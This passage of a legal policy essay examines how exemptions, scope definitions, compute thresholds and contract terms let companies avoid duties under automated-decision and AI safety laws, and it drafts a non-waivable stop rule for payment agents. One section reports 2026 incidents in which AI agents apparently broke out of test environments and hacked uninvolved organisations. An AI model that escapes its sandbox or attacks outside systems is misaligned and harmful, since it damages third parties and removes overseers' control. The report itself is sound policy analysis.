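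The new law may have removed a protection that job applicants rarely had in practice. That is a weak argument for the change, because employers who neglected the safeguards under a ban have little reason to provide them now.

Nobody has reliable figures on how common these decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions. Among large businesses it was 10%. The ICO says the figures are low partly because many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" on the grounds that a person is still involved. But organisations choose that label themselves, and the recruitment report suggests that it is sometimes wrong.

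The safeguards also depend on the regulator acting when companies ignore them. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics are threatening legal action against the ICO, which they accuse of ignoring thousands of complaints. The consultation on the ICO's draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, but *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report published on 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming.

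### The Platform Work Directive leaves out the exemptions

The EU took the opposite approach for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) covers any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Such a decision "shall be taken by a human being".

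The directive has no exemption for contracts or consent. Under a recital, platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data, because workers can rarely refuse freely. Most of the rules on software also protect self-employed workers, so a platform cannot avoid them by calling its drivers independent contractors.

The definition of an automated decision-making system is also wider than Article 22's, because it includes systems that "support" significant decisions as well as those that take them. Uber could not avoid these duties by pointing to its team in Kraków. It would owe a driver an explanation and, if it closed the account, written reasons. If the driver asked for a review, Uber would have two weeks to reply, compared with the GDPR's general deadline of one month.

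However, "taken by a human being" has the same problem as "solely", since a platform could have someone approve hundreds of account closures a day. The directive makes such sham decisions somewhat harder, because platforms must give the people who oversee the software enough training and authority, including to override it, and may not punish them for using that authority.

Platforms can also harm a driver without closing the account, because software that offers fewer rides may cost the driver as much income as a week's suspension. One of the first disputes under the new rule will probably be whether this counts as equivalent harm. If it does not, platforms will have a reason to reduce drivers' work gradually instead of suspending them.

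The strongest objection to a rule without exemptions is that some decisions can't wait. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver is drunk, under such a rule the platform needs someone awake to suspend the account. A large platform can afford night staff, but a small one may struggle to, which could put passengers in danger. The contract exemption in Article 22 could cover such emergencies, but its wording also lets companies claim it for many other decisions.

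### Which states have complied?

Member states had until 2 December 2026, three days ago, to put the directive into national law. There does not yet seem to be a reliable list of those that met the deadline.

Earlier reports suggest that several EU states are late in implementing the Platform Work Directive. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* noted that Hungary had not yet taken any steps. O'Byrne, in *A practical roadmap for employer compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive*, wrote that work on the Irish legislation had begun. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, still considered it unclear how states would implement the rules. *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on Germany's plans, treats the directive as a chance to go beyond its minimum standards. It says the EU hopes to protect more than 28 million people.

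Delay matters more with a directive than with the GDPR, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a driver's country is late in implementing the directive, the driver cannot sue Uber for breaching Article 10(5), although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Until the new law takes effect, the driver can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, with its exemptions.

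### New York City lets employers judge for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers using these tools have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Employers may still use a tool that does badly in the audit, so the law needs no exemptions for contracts or consent.

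The law has a narrow scope because it applies only if the tool's output is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers fall outside the law if their managers play the predominant role in the decision.

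Suppose a shop chain judges applicants by a software score, a written test and a manager's rating. If the software counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, the chain needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33% each for the software and the test and 34% for the manager's rating, it no longer needs one, though the software may still reject much the same people.

The employer makes this assessment itself and does not have to show it to anyone. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found published audits from 18 (less than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

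The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an outsider cannot tell why an employer has no audit. The employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be ignoring its duties. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported that each group's selection rate was more than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. American employers often treat 80% as a warning threshold for discrimination. The tools may be fair, but employers with poor results may also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them. The published audits, of which there seem to have been only 116 by early November 2024, are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

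The law did lead some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). There seems to be no count of these employers, and they may have been the least likely to use a bad tool.

### When someone checked New York's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

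New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance with Local Law 144. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law and the companies were the same, so the difference came from how carefully each office checked.

The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that software is screening them. The department also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. A system that relies on complaints is therefore least effective against employers that hide their use of these tools.

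The penalty is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,500, but the risk of having to pay was close to zero.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections would catch covered employers that ignore the law, but not the shop chain that changed its weights. Fisher Phillips reports that state legislators have proposed bills to close that gap and let applicants sue employers and the companies that develop or sell the tools.

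### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology while writing its rules. A 2023 draft covered technology that merely helped people make decisions. The formal proposal of November 2024 required the technology to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that was a key factor. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and they define substantial replacement as deciding without human involvement.

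The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to notify people, explain decisions on request and generally let them opt out. The rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. The 2024 proposal also covered insurance and access to essential goods, but the final text does not.

In California, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European one and stricter than the one for British intelligence services. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by having an employee just click "confirm".

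The narrower definition still leaves out a lot. The agency estimated that its changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, the news site CalMatters reported in May 2025. Some of that reduction came from dropping rules on advertising rather than from the new definition.

A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Employers also do not have to offer it for some hiring decisions if their software works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully. A company that uses the appeal exception ends up with roughly the British system, in which software decides and the person may object afterwards.

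Marta would probably get little from the Californian rules, even though lending is on the list. California's privacy law does not cover data that banks collect under the federal financial privacy law. That data includes most of what she would write on a loan application.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions and required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires notice, explanations and human review of adverse decisions.

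### Scope words against exemptions

The table compares the laws using two kinds of human review. In the quick review, an employee confirms the software's result in 30 seconds. In the careful review, a trained employee spends 15 minutes on the file and is free to disagree, but usually follows the software.

| Law | Start | Quick review | Careful review | Role of contract or consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
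| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Covered | Outside | Either can lift the ban |
| UK Act | February 2026 | Covered | Outside | Matters mainly for sensitive data |
| Platform Work Directive | December 2026 | Covered | Covered | None |
| Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Probably covered | Covered only if the software counts most | None |
| California | January 2027 | Covered | Outside | None, but a human appeal can replace the opt-out |

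Local Law 144 is the clearest evidence that removing exemptions does not make a rule effective. The law has no exemptions for contracts or consent, yet fewer than one in twenty of the employers in the study had published an audit. Employers could avoid the law by concluding that their software had too little influence on their decisions for it to apply.

An employer outside the law also leaves less evidence than a company that uses an exemption. A European bank that relies on the contract exemption has to inform its customers, while the shop chain with the adjusted weights tells nobody. This makes scope words a more dangerous weakness than exemptions, and harder to measure.

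The best argument for defining a law's scope narrowly is that a broad definition would cover harmless uses of software, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applications by date. That is a serious problem if the law bans what it covers, but less so if it only requires an explanation, which is why the Platform Work Directive can cover systems that only support a decision. The Directive reserves its strictest rule, that a human must decide, for a few serious cases.

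The British change could test whether companies avoid Article 22 mainly because they fear the ban. If they do, more of them should admit to automated decisions now that the ban has mostly gone, and the share of businesses reporting such decisions should rise from 1% faster than their use of the technology. If it doesn't, the cost of the safeguards or ignorance of the law is probably enough to stop companies from reporting them.

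### Why enforcement limits the comparison

Only Article 22 and Local Law 144 have applied long enough to produce evidence, and different kinds of authority enforce them. The Dutch regulator could fine Uber €825 million, a case that *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) uses to illustrate Article 22. The New York department that enforces Local Law 144 found one violation where auditors found 17. Local Law 144 might look like a success if the Dutch regulator had enforced it, so the difference in results may come from enforcement rather than from how wide the exemptions are.

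The laws also protect people in different positions. Uber's drivers knew that they had lost their accounts, whereas job applicants usually never learn what caused their rejection. Even with identical wording and equally active regulators, a law for drivers would probably produce more cases than a law for applicants.

These figures therefore cannot show how many decisions each design exempts. In New York, a researcher would first have to know which of the 373 employers without a published audit used hiring software, and how much weight they gave it. Only the employers have that information, and the law does not require them to record it.

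## Which AI safety duties can be avoided through exemptions or contract terms?

Few AI safety laws copy the contract and consent exemptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A chatbot user can't, for example, waive the developer's duty to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The weak points in these laws are more like the word "solely" in Article 22, which limits that rule to fully automated decisions. Definitions and thresholds decide whether a duty applies, and the company is usually the first to interpret them. Under the EU's AI Act, the company's terms of use can also affect whether a duty applies.

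The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties start later. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer. If Marta's bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

### Listed uses that are not "high-risk"

An annex to the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

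Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm", for example because it does not "materially" influence a decision. The exemption can apply if the system performs a "narrow procedural task", improves work a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or does a "preparatory task". Software that copies figures from Marta's scanned payslips into a table would probably qualify. Without the exemption, its provider would need the same safety paperwork as a company whose software refuses loans.

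Under the AI Act, the provider of a listed system assesses for itself whether the system is exempt from the high-risk rules, and nobody has to approve that assessment. SCHUFA claimed under Article 22 of the GDPR that its credit scores merely prepared other companies' decisions, and the Court of Justice did not reject that claim until 2023. The AI Act handles cases like SCHUFA's better than Article 22 did, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Credit scoring therefore cannot use the exemption. A tool that summarises case files for judges might be able to, and its provider could argue that the judge still reads the file.

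The main check on providers is publicity, since a provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty to save companies work. EU governments wanted to keep it, and the final amendment seems to retain it but require less information. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

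The register would let researchers count the systems whose providers rely on the exemption, which nobody can do for New York City's hiring law. The count would still miss any system whose provider wrongly concludes that it is not a listed use, because the provider would not register it.

No provider has yet avoided a duty this way, because the amendment postponed the rules for listed uses until December 2027. But there is reason to expect disputes. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act and could not tell whether 40% of them were high-risk. The final text has clearer conditions, so that share may be lower now.

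### Who decides what a system is for?

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that sells a general chatbot can state in its terms that customers may not use it to decide on loans.

Suppose Marta's bank ignores that and has the chatbot assess applications. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of one, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The original provider would normally have to cooperate with the bank and give it the technical information it needs to comply. But Article 25(2) lifts that duty if the original provider has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

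This is closest to what Meta tried with its Facebook terms, because one sentence written by the company removes a legal duty. It is easier to justify, however, because the chatbot company cannot know what every customer does, whereas the bank knows that it is deciding on loans. Without the rule, a small developer could have to provide documentation to any customer that misused its product.

Shifting duties to customers who break a provider's ban on certain uses works badly when the provider knows that many customers break the ban and keeps their subscriptions. Those customers probably cannot fulfil the duties, because only the provider knows how the model was trained and tested. Sales materials make it somewhat harder for providers to avoid duties this way, since a company that forbids lending decisions in its terms but advertises to lenders has shown that it intends that use.

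Contract terms can also affect which company is responsible for a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, a developer can clearly exclude the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU, that company counts as the model's provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. The licence would probably not count as a clear exclusion under the guidelines, because it still let people in the EU use products that contained the models.

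### What the companies' terms contain

AI companies forbid many risky uses. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. The developers alone decided what counted as acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced the rules. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas" without human review. Its list of sensitive areas, which includes employment, credit, insurance and migration, overlaps heavily with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

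These bans may prevent harm, and developers would probably want them even if no law existed. A published ban is therefore weak evidence that a company is trying to avoid a duty. The company's response when customers break the ban would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish that information.

*Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024) examined the terms of generative AI companies in early 2023. It concluded that providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their own models produce the content. This leaves users mainly responsible for that content. The analytics company TermScout found that, in contracts between businesses, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 38% capped the customer's. Liability caps are also common in ordinary software contracts.

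OpenAI has relied on such terms in a case about safety. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In its answer that November, OpenAI argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. This was a defence against a claim for compensation and did not exempt OpenAI from any safety law. A contract between the company and its users would not bind a regulator enforcing such a law.

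Contract terms also don't bind people who never accepted them. This became important in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of uninvolved companies during tests.

### Agents that left the test environment

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 2 August it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

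Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, which enforces those rules. In August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

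The EU AI Act may not cover an agent's escape from testing, because Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute over this exclusion, and *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, summarises both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers it very clear that the Act does not apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say an escape puts the agent into service.

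An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and then affected the EU market. OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it does not address Scannell's point about the text, because the exclusion does not depend on whether the test went wrong. Article 2(8) withdraws the exclusion for testing in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data. Neither company planned such a trial, so an agent getting loose on the internet does not meet the definition.

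### Was the model only being tested?

The Commission may have a better argument that the Act covers an unreleased model if staff were already using it for their work. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that models they never release fall outside the Act.

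In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) interprets the Act as covering a system once a company starts using it internally, but not research and testing before then. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If a lab's staff in the EU use an unreleased system, the lab has therefore arguably put it into service.

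That reading works for AI systems, which are finished tools. But the duties to manage the most serious risks apply to models, the trained networks inside those tools, and the definition does not mention models. In response, Apollo Research cites recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could claim this exception for a model that only helps its researchers, though the claim is harder to defend after the model has broken into another company's systems.

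Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An AI lab that uses a model to design its next commercial model is doing research, but it also has a commercial purpose. If "sole" has its ordinary meaning, the exclusion should not apply. Nobody has tested this in court, and Pistillo describes the whole question of internal use as open.

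The wording also gives labs a reason to keep strong models in-house for longer. A company may never sell its most capable model, and if that model falls outside the Act, the company can use it with fewer duties than if it sold the model. There is no evidence that labs delay releases for this purpose, and they have other reasons to delay, such as cost and safety concerns.

The exclusion has a good justification. Companies have to test for dangerous abilities before release, and a company that faced fines for whatever it found might look less carefully. University researchers would also struggle with rules written for commercial products. These reasons support protecting testing, but they do not obviously support protecting the company when the test environment fails and an outsider is harmed.

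As of early December, the Commission has not opened formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it may open them in December or January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this approach some support because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may stem from their "development" as well as their use. But Article 55 applies only to models the Act covers, so the Commission would still have to connect the escaped model to the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

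Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have publicly argued that the Act does not cover the incidents. If the Commission fails, both companies will have benefited from the exclusion without drafting anything to obtain it. Victims could still sue, but mostly under national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews the MEP Brando Benifei about the gap the Commission left when it withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability.

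### A threshold that technical progress moves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Unlike the AI Act, it explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models, so they cannot avoid this duty by keeping a model in-house. The law's weak point is its definition of a "frontier model", which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

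Legislators chose a threshold based on computing power because a developer can estimate that before training starts, while nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model will be. The threshold also spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford that much computing power.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes the training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so Anthropic seems to have counted in much the same way as the law. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan wrote only "most", so the company's largest models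 could still exceed the threshold.

SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained even one frontier model must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies only when a developer releases a new frontier model, so it would not apply to a Claude model below the frontier threshold. Anthropic is unlikely to avoid the duty deliberately, since it already publishes long safety reports on its models and supported SB 53 before it passed. A less careful company could legally use the same gap to avoid publishing transparency reports.

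The gap will probably widen. Suppose a model needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and better training methods halve that number each year. Next year a developer could build an equally capable model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and would not have to publish a transparency report, although the model would be no safer. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, warned that compute thresholds "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk" as developers improve smaller models, for instance through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

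The EU's threshold is harder to avoid. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a provider may argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as high-impact based on benchmarks, the number of users and other criteria. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that legislators update the definition.

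SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Some redactions are clearly sensible, such as removing instructions for defeating a safeguard. But the company decides first, and no authority has to weigh the secret against the public's interest, as a court does under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

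### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with a minimum spending test, but it covered some distilled models trained with much less computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue thresholds keep compliance costs away from small firms, but a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a very powerful model and remain below them.

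In Congress, three proposals would give a federal regulator power over the most advanced models. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how much they differ:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves a company fewer duties to avoid.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Much would depend on the meaning of "release", because a model like the one in the Hugging Face incident might never need approval.
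- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

That last duty would be the hardest to remove by contract. Hugging Face had not agreed to any terms for the test that went wrong, so OpenAI could not have relied on a clause limiting its liability. A developer could still require its business customers to reimburse it for such claims. Victims would keep their rights, but the developer would have less reason to be careful.

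### Avoidance that has happened, and avoidance that could

| Duty | What can keep a company outside it | Reason for the limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, AI Act | The provider's own finding of no significant risk | Spares harmless tools | None possible yet; the rules start in December 2027 |
| Sharing documentation, AI Act | Terms that forbid high-risk uses | The provider cannot foresee every use | Such terms are common; no known case of a provider relying on them |
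| Model safety rules, AI Act | Research and testing before release | Protects research and early testing | Disputed in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases |
| Transparency reports, SB 53 | Training with 10²⁶ operations or less | Easy to measure; spares small developers | Most 2026 Claude models fall below it, according to Kaplan |
| Compensation for harm | Liability caps and bans on misuse | Normal in software contracts | OpenAI cited its terms in court |

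Only the last two rows contain documented effects, and neither proves that a company set out to escape a safety law. The evidence is thin partly because the laws are new and partly because it depends on disclosure. Anyone can read a company's terms, but outsiders learned how much computing power Claude models had used because Anthropic chose to publish it. If a company doesn't disclose a model below the threshold, outsiders can't tell that it exists.

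## How can a duty be drafted so that a contract cannot remove it?

Imagine that a legislator worries about AI agents that can spend money, and writes this rule:

> The deployer of an AI agent that can move money must keep a human able to stop it, unless the user agrees otherwise.

The last five words let any company remove the duty by adding a sentence to its terms of service. Other laws contain wording that prevents this, mostly to protect consumers, borrowers and people injured by faulty products. Legislators could borrow much of it for AI safety, although every technique has drawbacks.

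The rule is invented, but on 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a service that lets its agents pay merchants by card. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the user sees the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This seems to be the company's choice, not a legal requirement, and OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

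### How the terms cancel the duty

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on the day of the launch, make the user responsible for what the agent does. The user must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", monitor the accounts and report errors to the bank. This is arguably reasonable, because the company cannot know which purchases a customer wanted. There is not yet any duty to keep a human able to stop the agent, so the terms do not remove one.

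If the invented rule became law, a company with terms like these could argue that its users had already agreed to oversee their agents themselves. If a court required more explicit agreement, the company could add "You agree that your agent may complete payments without interruption". Users would accept the new terms by continuing to use the service, and the duty would end for all of them on the same day.

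The company might not need the exception. The terms begin by stating that the user decides how to use the agent, which sounds like a description of a deployer. But the EU's AI Act does not count people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers. If the new rule borrowed that definition, an agent that did somebody's shopping might have no deployer.

Suppose Marta's bank finally lends her €5,000, and she asks such an agent to find and buy a used car. The agent picks a fake advertisement. Marta notices that the photos come from another website and wants to stop the payment. Under the invented rule, whether she can stop it depends on a contract term she accepted months earlier.

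### People who never signed

Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects the person who makes the agreement. Marta applies for the loan and the software refuses her, so if anyone can accept the risk of an automated decision, she can. But credit agencies also score people with whom they have no contract.

Many AI safety duties protect people other than the user. A criminal could hijack Marta's agent and pass stolen money through her account, or a faulty agent could send a small shop thousands of mistaken orders. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, lists who might have to bear the loss from an agent's mistake: the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company. Marta can accept a loss for herself, but she has no authority to accept one for the shop. Showing that something is necessary for her contract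 with the AI company doesn't justify a loss to the shop either, because the shop gets nothing from that contract.

Financial law already includes duties that a contract cannot remove. Some American brokers used to let clients send unchecked orders to stock exchanges through the broker's connection. In 2010 the US financial regulator required brokers to keep risk controls under their "direct and exclusive control", so an ordinary client cannot take them over by contract. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that cancels all their unfilled orders.

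In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm some $460 million. The orders also distorted the prices of dozens of stocks, affecting investors who had nothing to do with Knight. The firm later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the 2010 rule.

The argument is much weaker when the user alone bears the risk. In Wagman's example, someone asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and lets the airline's own agent remove the checked bags from the deal. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Only the family lost anything. If the user would rather risk this than approve each booking, a legislator needs another reason to interfere.

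Consumer laws void waivers even when only the signer is at risk, because a click on standard terms is poor evidence that the signer chose them. That reason does not apply when the choice is real. Users should therefore be able to give up a protection through a separate setting that explains the risk, but only if the protection benefits no one else.

Some cases are harder to sort. Someone who discusses self-harm with a chatbot bears the risk alone but may be in no state to judge it, so consent should not remove the safeguards. When someone connects an agent to a joint account, the company sees a single user, even though the other account holder is also at risk. Nearly every choice affects somebody else a little, so a law that ignored consent whenever others were affected would leave almost no room for it. It seems sensible to count only substantial losses to others that the user would not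 have to compensate.

Individual choices also add up. Suppose 100,000 people use the same agent, and a faulty update makes each copy waste €50 a minute. Users lose €5 million if the company halts every copy after one minute, and €50 million if it takes ten. No user can stop the other 99,999 copies, so the redrafted duty has to give a stop function to the company as well as to the user.

### Clause 1: the duty itself

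> 1. A company that operates an AI agent for other people must ensure that the user can stop the agent at any time, and that trained staff can stop all its agents within one minute.

This version describes the company by what it does instead of using the word "deployer", so the terms of service cannot make Marta the responsible party. It also distinguishes stopping an agent from approving each payment, which the original wording left vague.

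Banks in the euro area have to deliver instant transfers within ten seconds, so a payment may already have left by the time Marta stops the agent. Stopping it mostly prevents further payments.

Somebody has to be awake to use it, and keeping one person on duty around the clock at €40 an hour costs about €350,000 a year. That is a trivial amount for OpenAI but not for a start-up with three employees.

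### Clause 2: real influence

> 2. Clause 1 applies if the agent largely determines whether, when or to whom money moves, even if a person confirms the payment.

If a rule covered only agents that pay "solely" by themselves, it would not apply to a shopping agent that requires a fingerprint scan for each purchase, even if users approve twenty purchases a day without reading them. Uber and SCHUFA used the same argument about human involvement to avoid Article 22 for years.

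The Court of Justice used a test similar to this clause in the SCHUFA case when it asked whether lenders "draw strongly" on a score. The Platform Work Directive goes further by covering systems that only "support" a decision.

A test of real influence is harder to apply, because someone has to find out how people actually use the agent. It can also cover too much. A budgeting app that reminds people to pay the rent influences whether money moves, but a legislator would not want to require a night shift for it. The wording "largely determines" probably excludes that app, but people will dispute cases in between, such as an app that fills in the payment form and leaves the user only to press a button.

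Such disputes matter less here because the duty is light. A company that the rule covers by mistake only has to provide a stop button and someone to oversee its agents.

### Clause 3: no waiver

> 3. No contract term or consent removes or limits these duties, whatever law the contract chooses. A company that asks a user to waive them breaches this law. A company may not refuse or worsen its service because a user keeps the stop function.

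Under California's privacy law, a contract term that waives a consumer's rights is "contrary to public policy" and "void and unenforceable", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The clause also covers promises not to sue on behalf of others, although federal arbitration law may override that part. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that federal law displaced a similar California rule against class action waivers.

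Under Article 25 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011), terms that "directly or indirectly waive or restrict" a consumer's rights do not bind the consumer. The word "indirectly" is useful because a term that makes the user responsible for all oversight could have the same effect as a waiver without mentioning any right.

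The closest model for AI safety is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 and covers software. Under Article 15, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, no contract can limit a company's liability towards the injured person. Article 5 gives the right to compensation to any human being who suffers damage, whether or not they bought the product. The company can pay less only if the injured person was also at fault, so a user's carelessness can reduce the user's own compensation but not a bystander's.

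The 1985 Directive it replaces had a matching article on contract terms, so companies have sold products for four decades without being able to exclude this liability. Non-waiver clauses therefore do not seem to make business impossible. But Marta could not use the new Directive to recover the money she sent to a fake seller, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and not purely financial losses.

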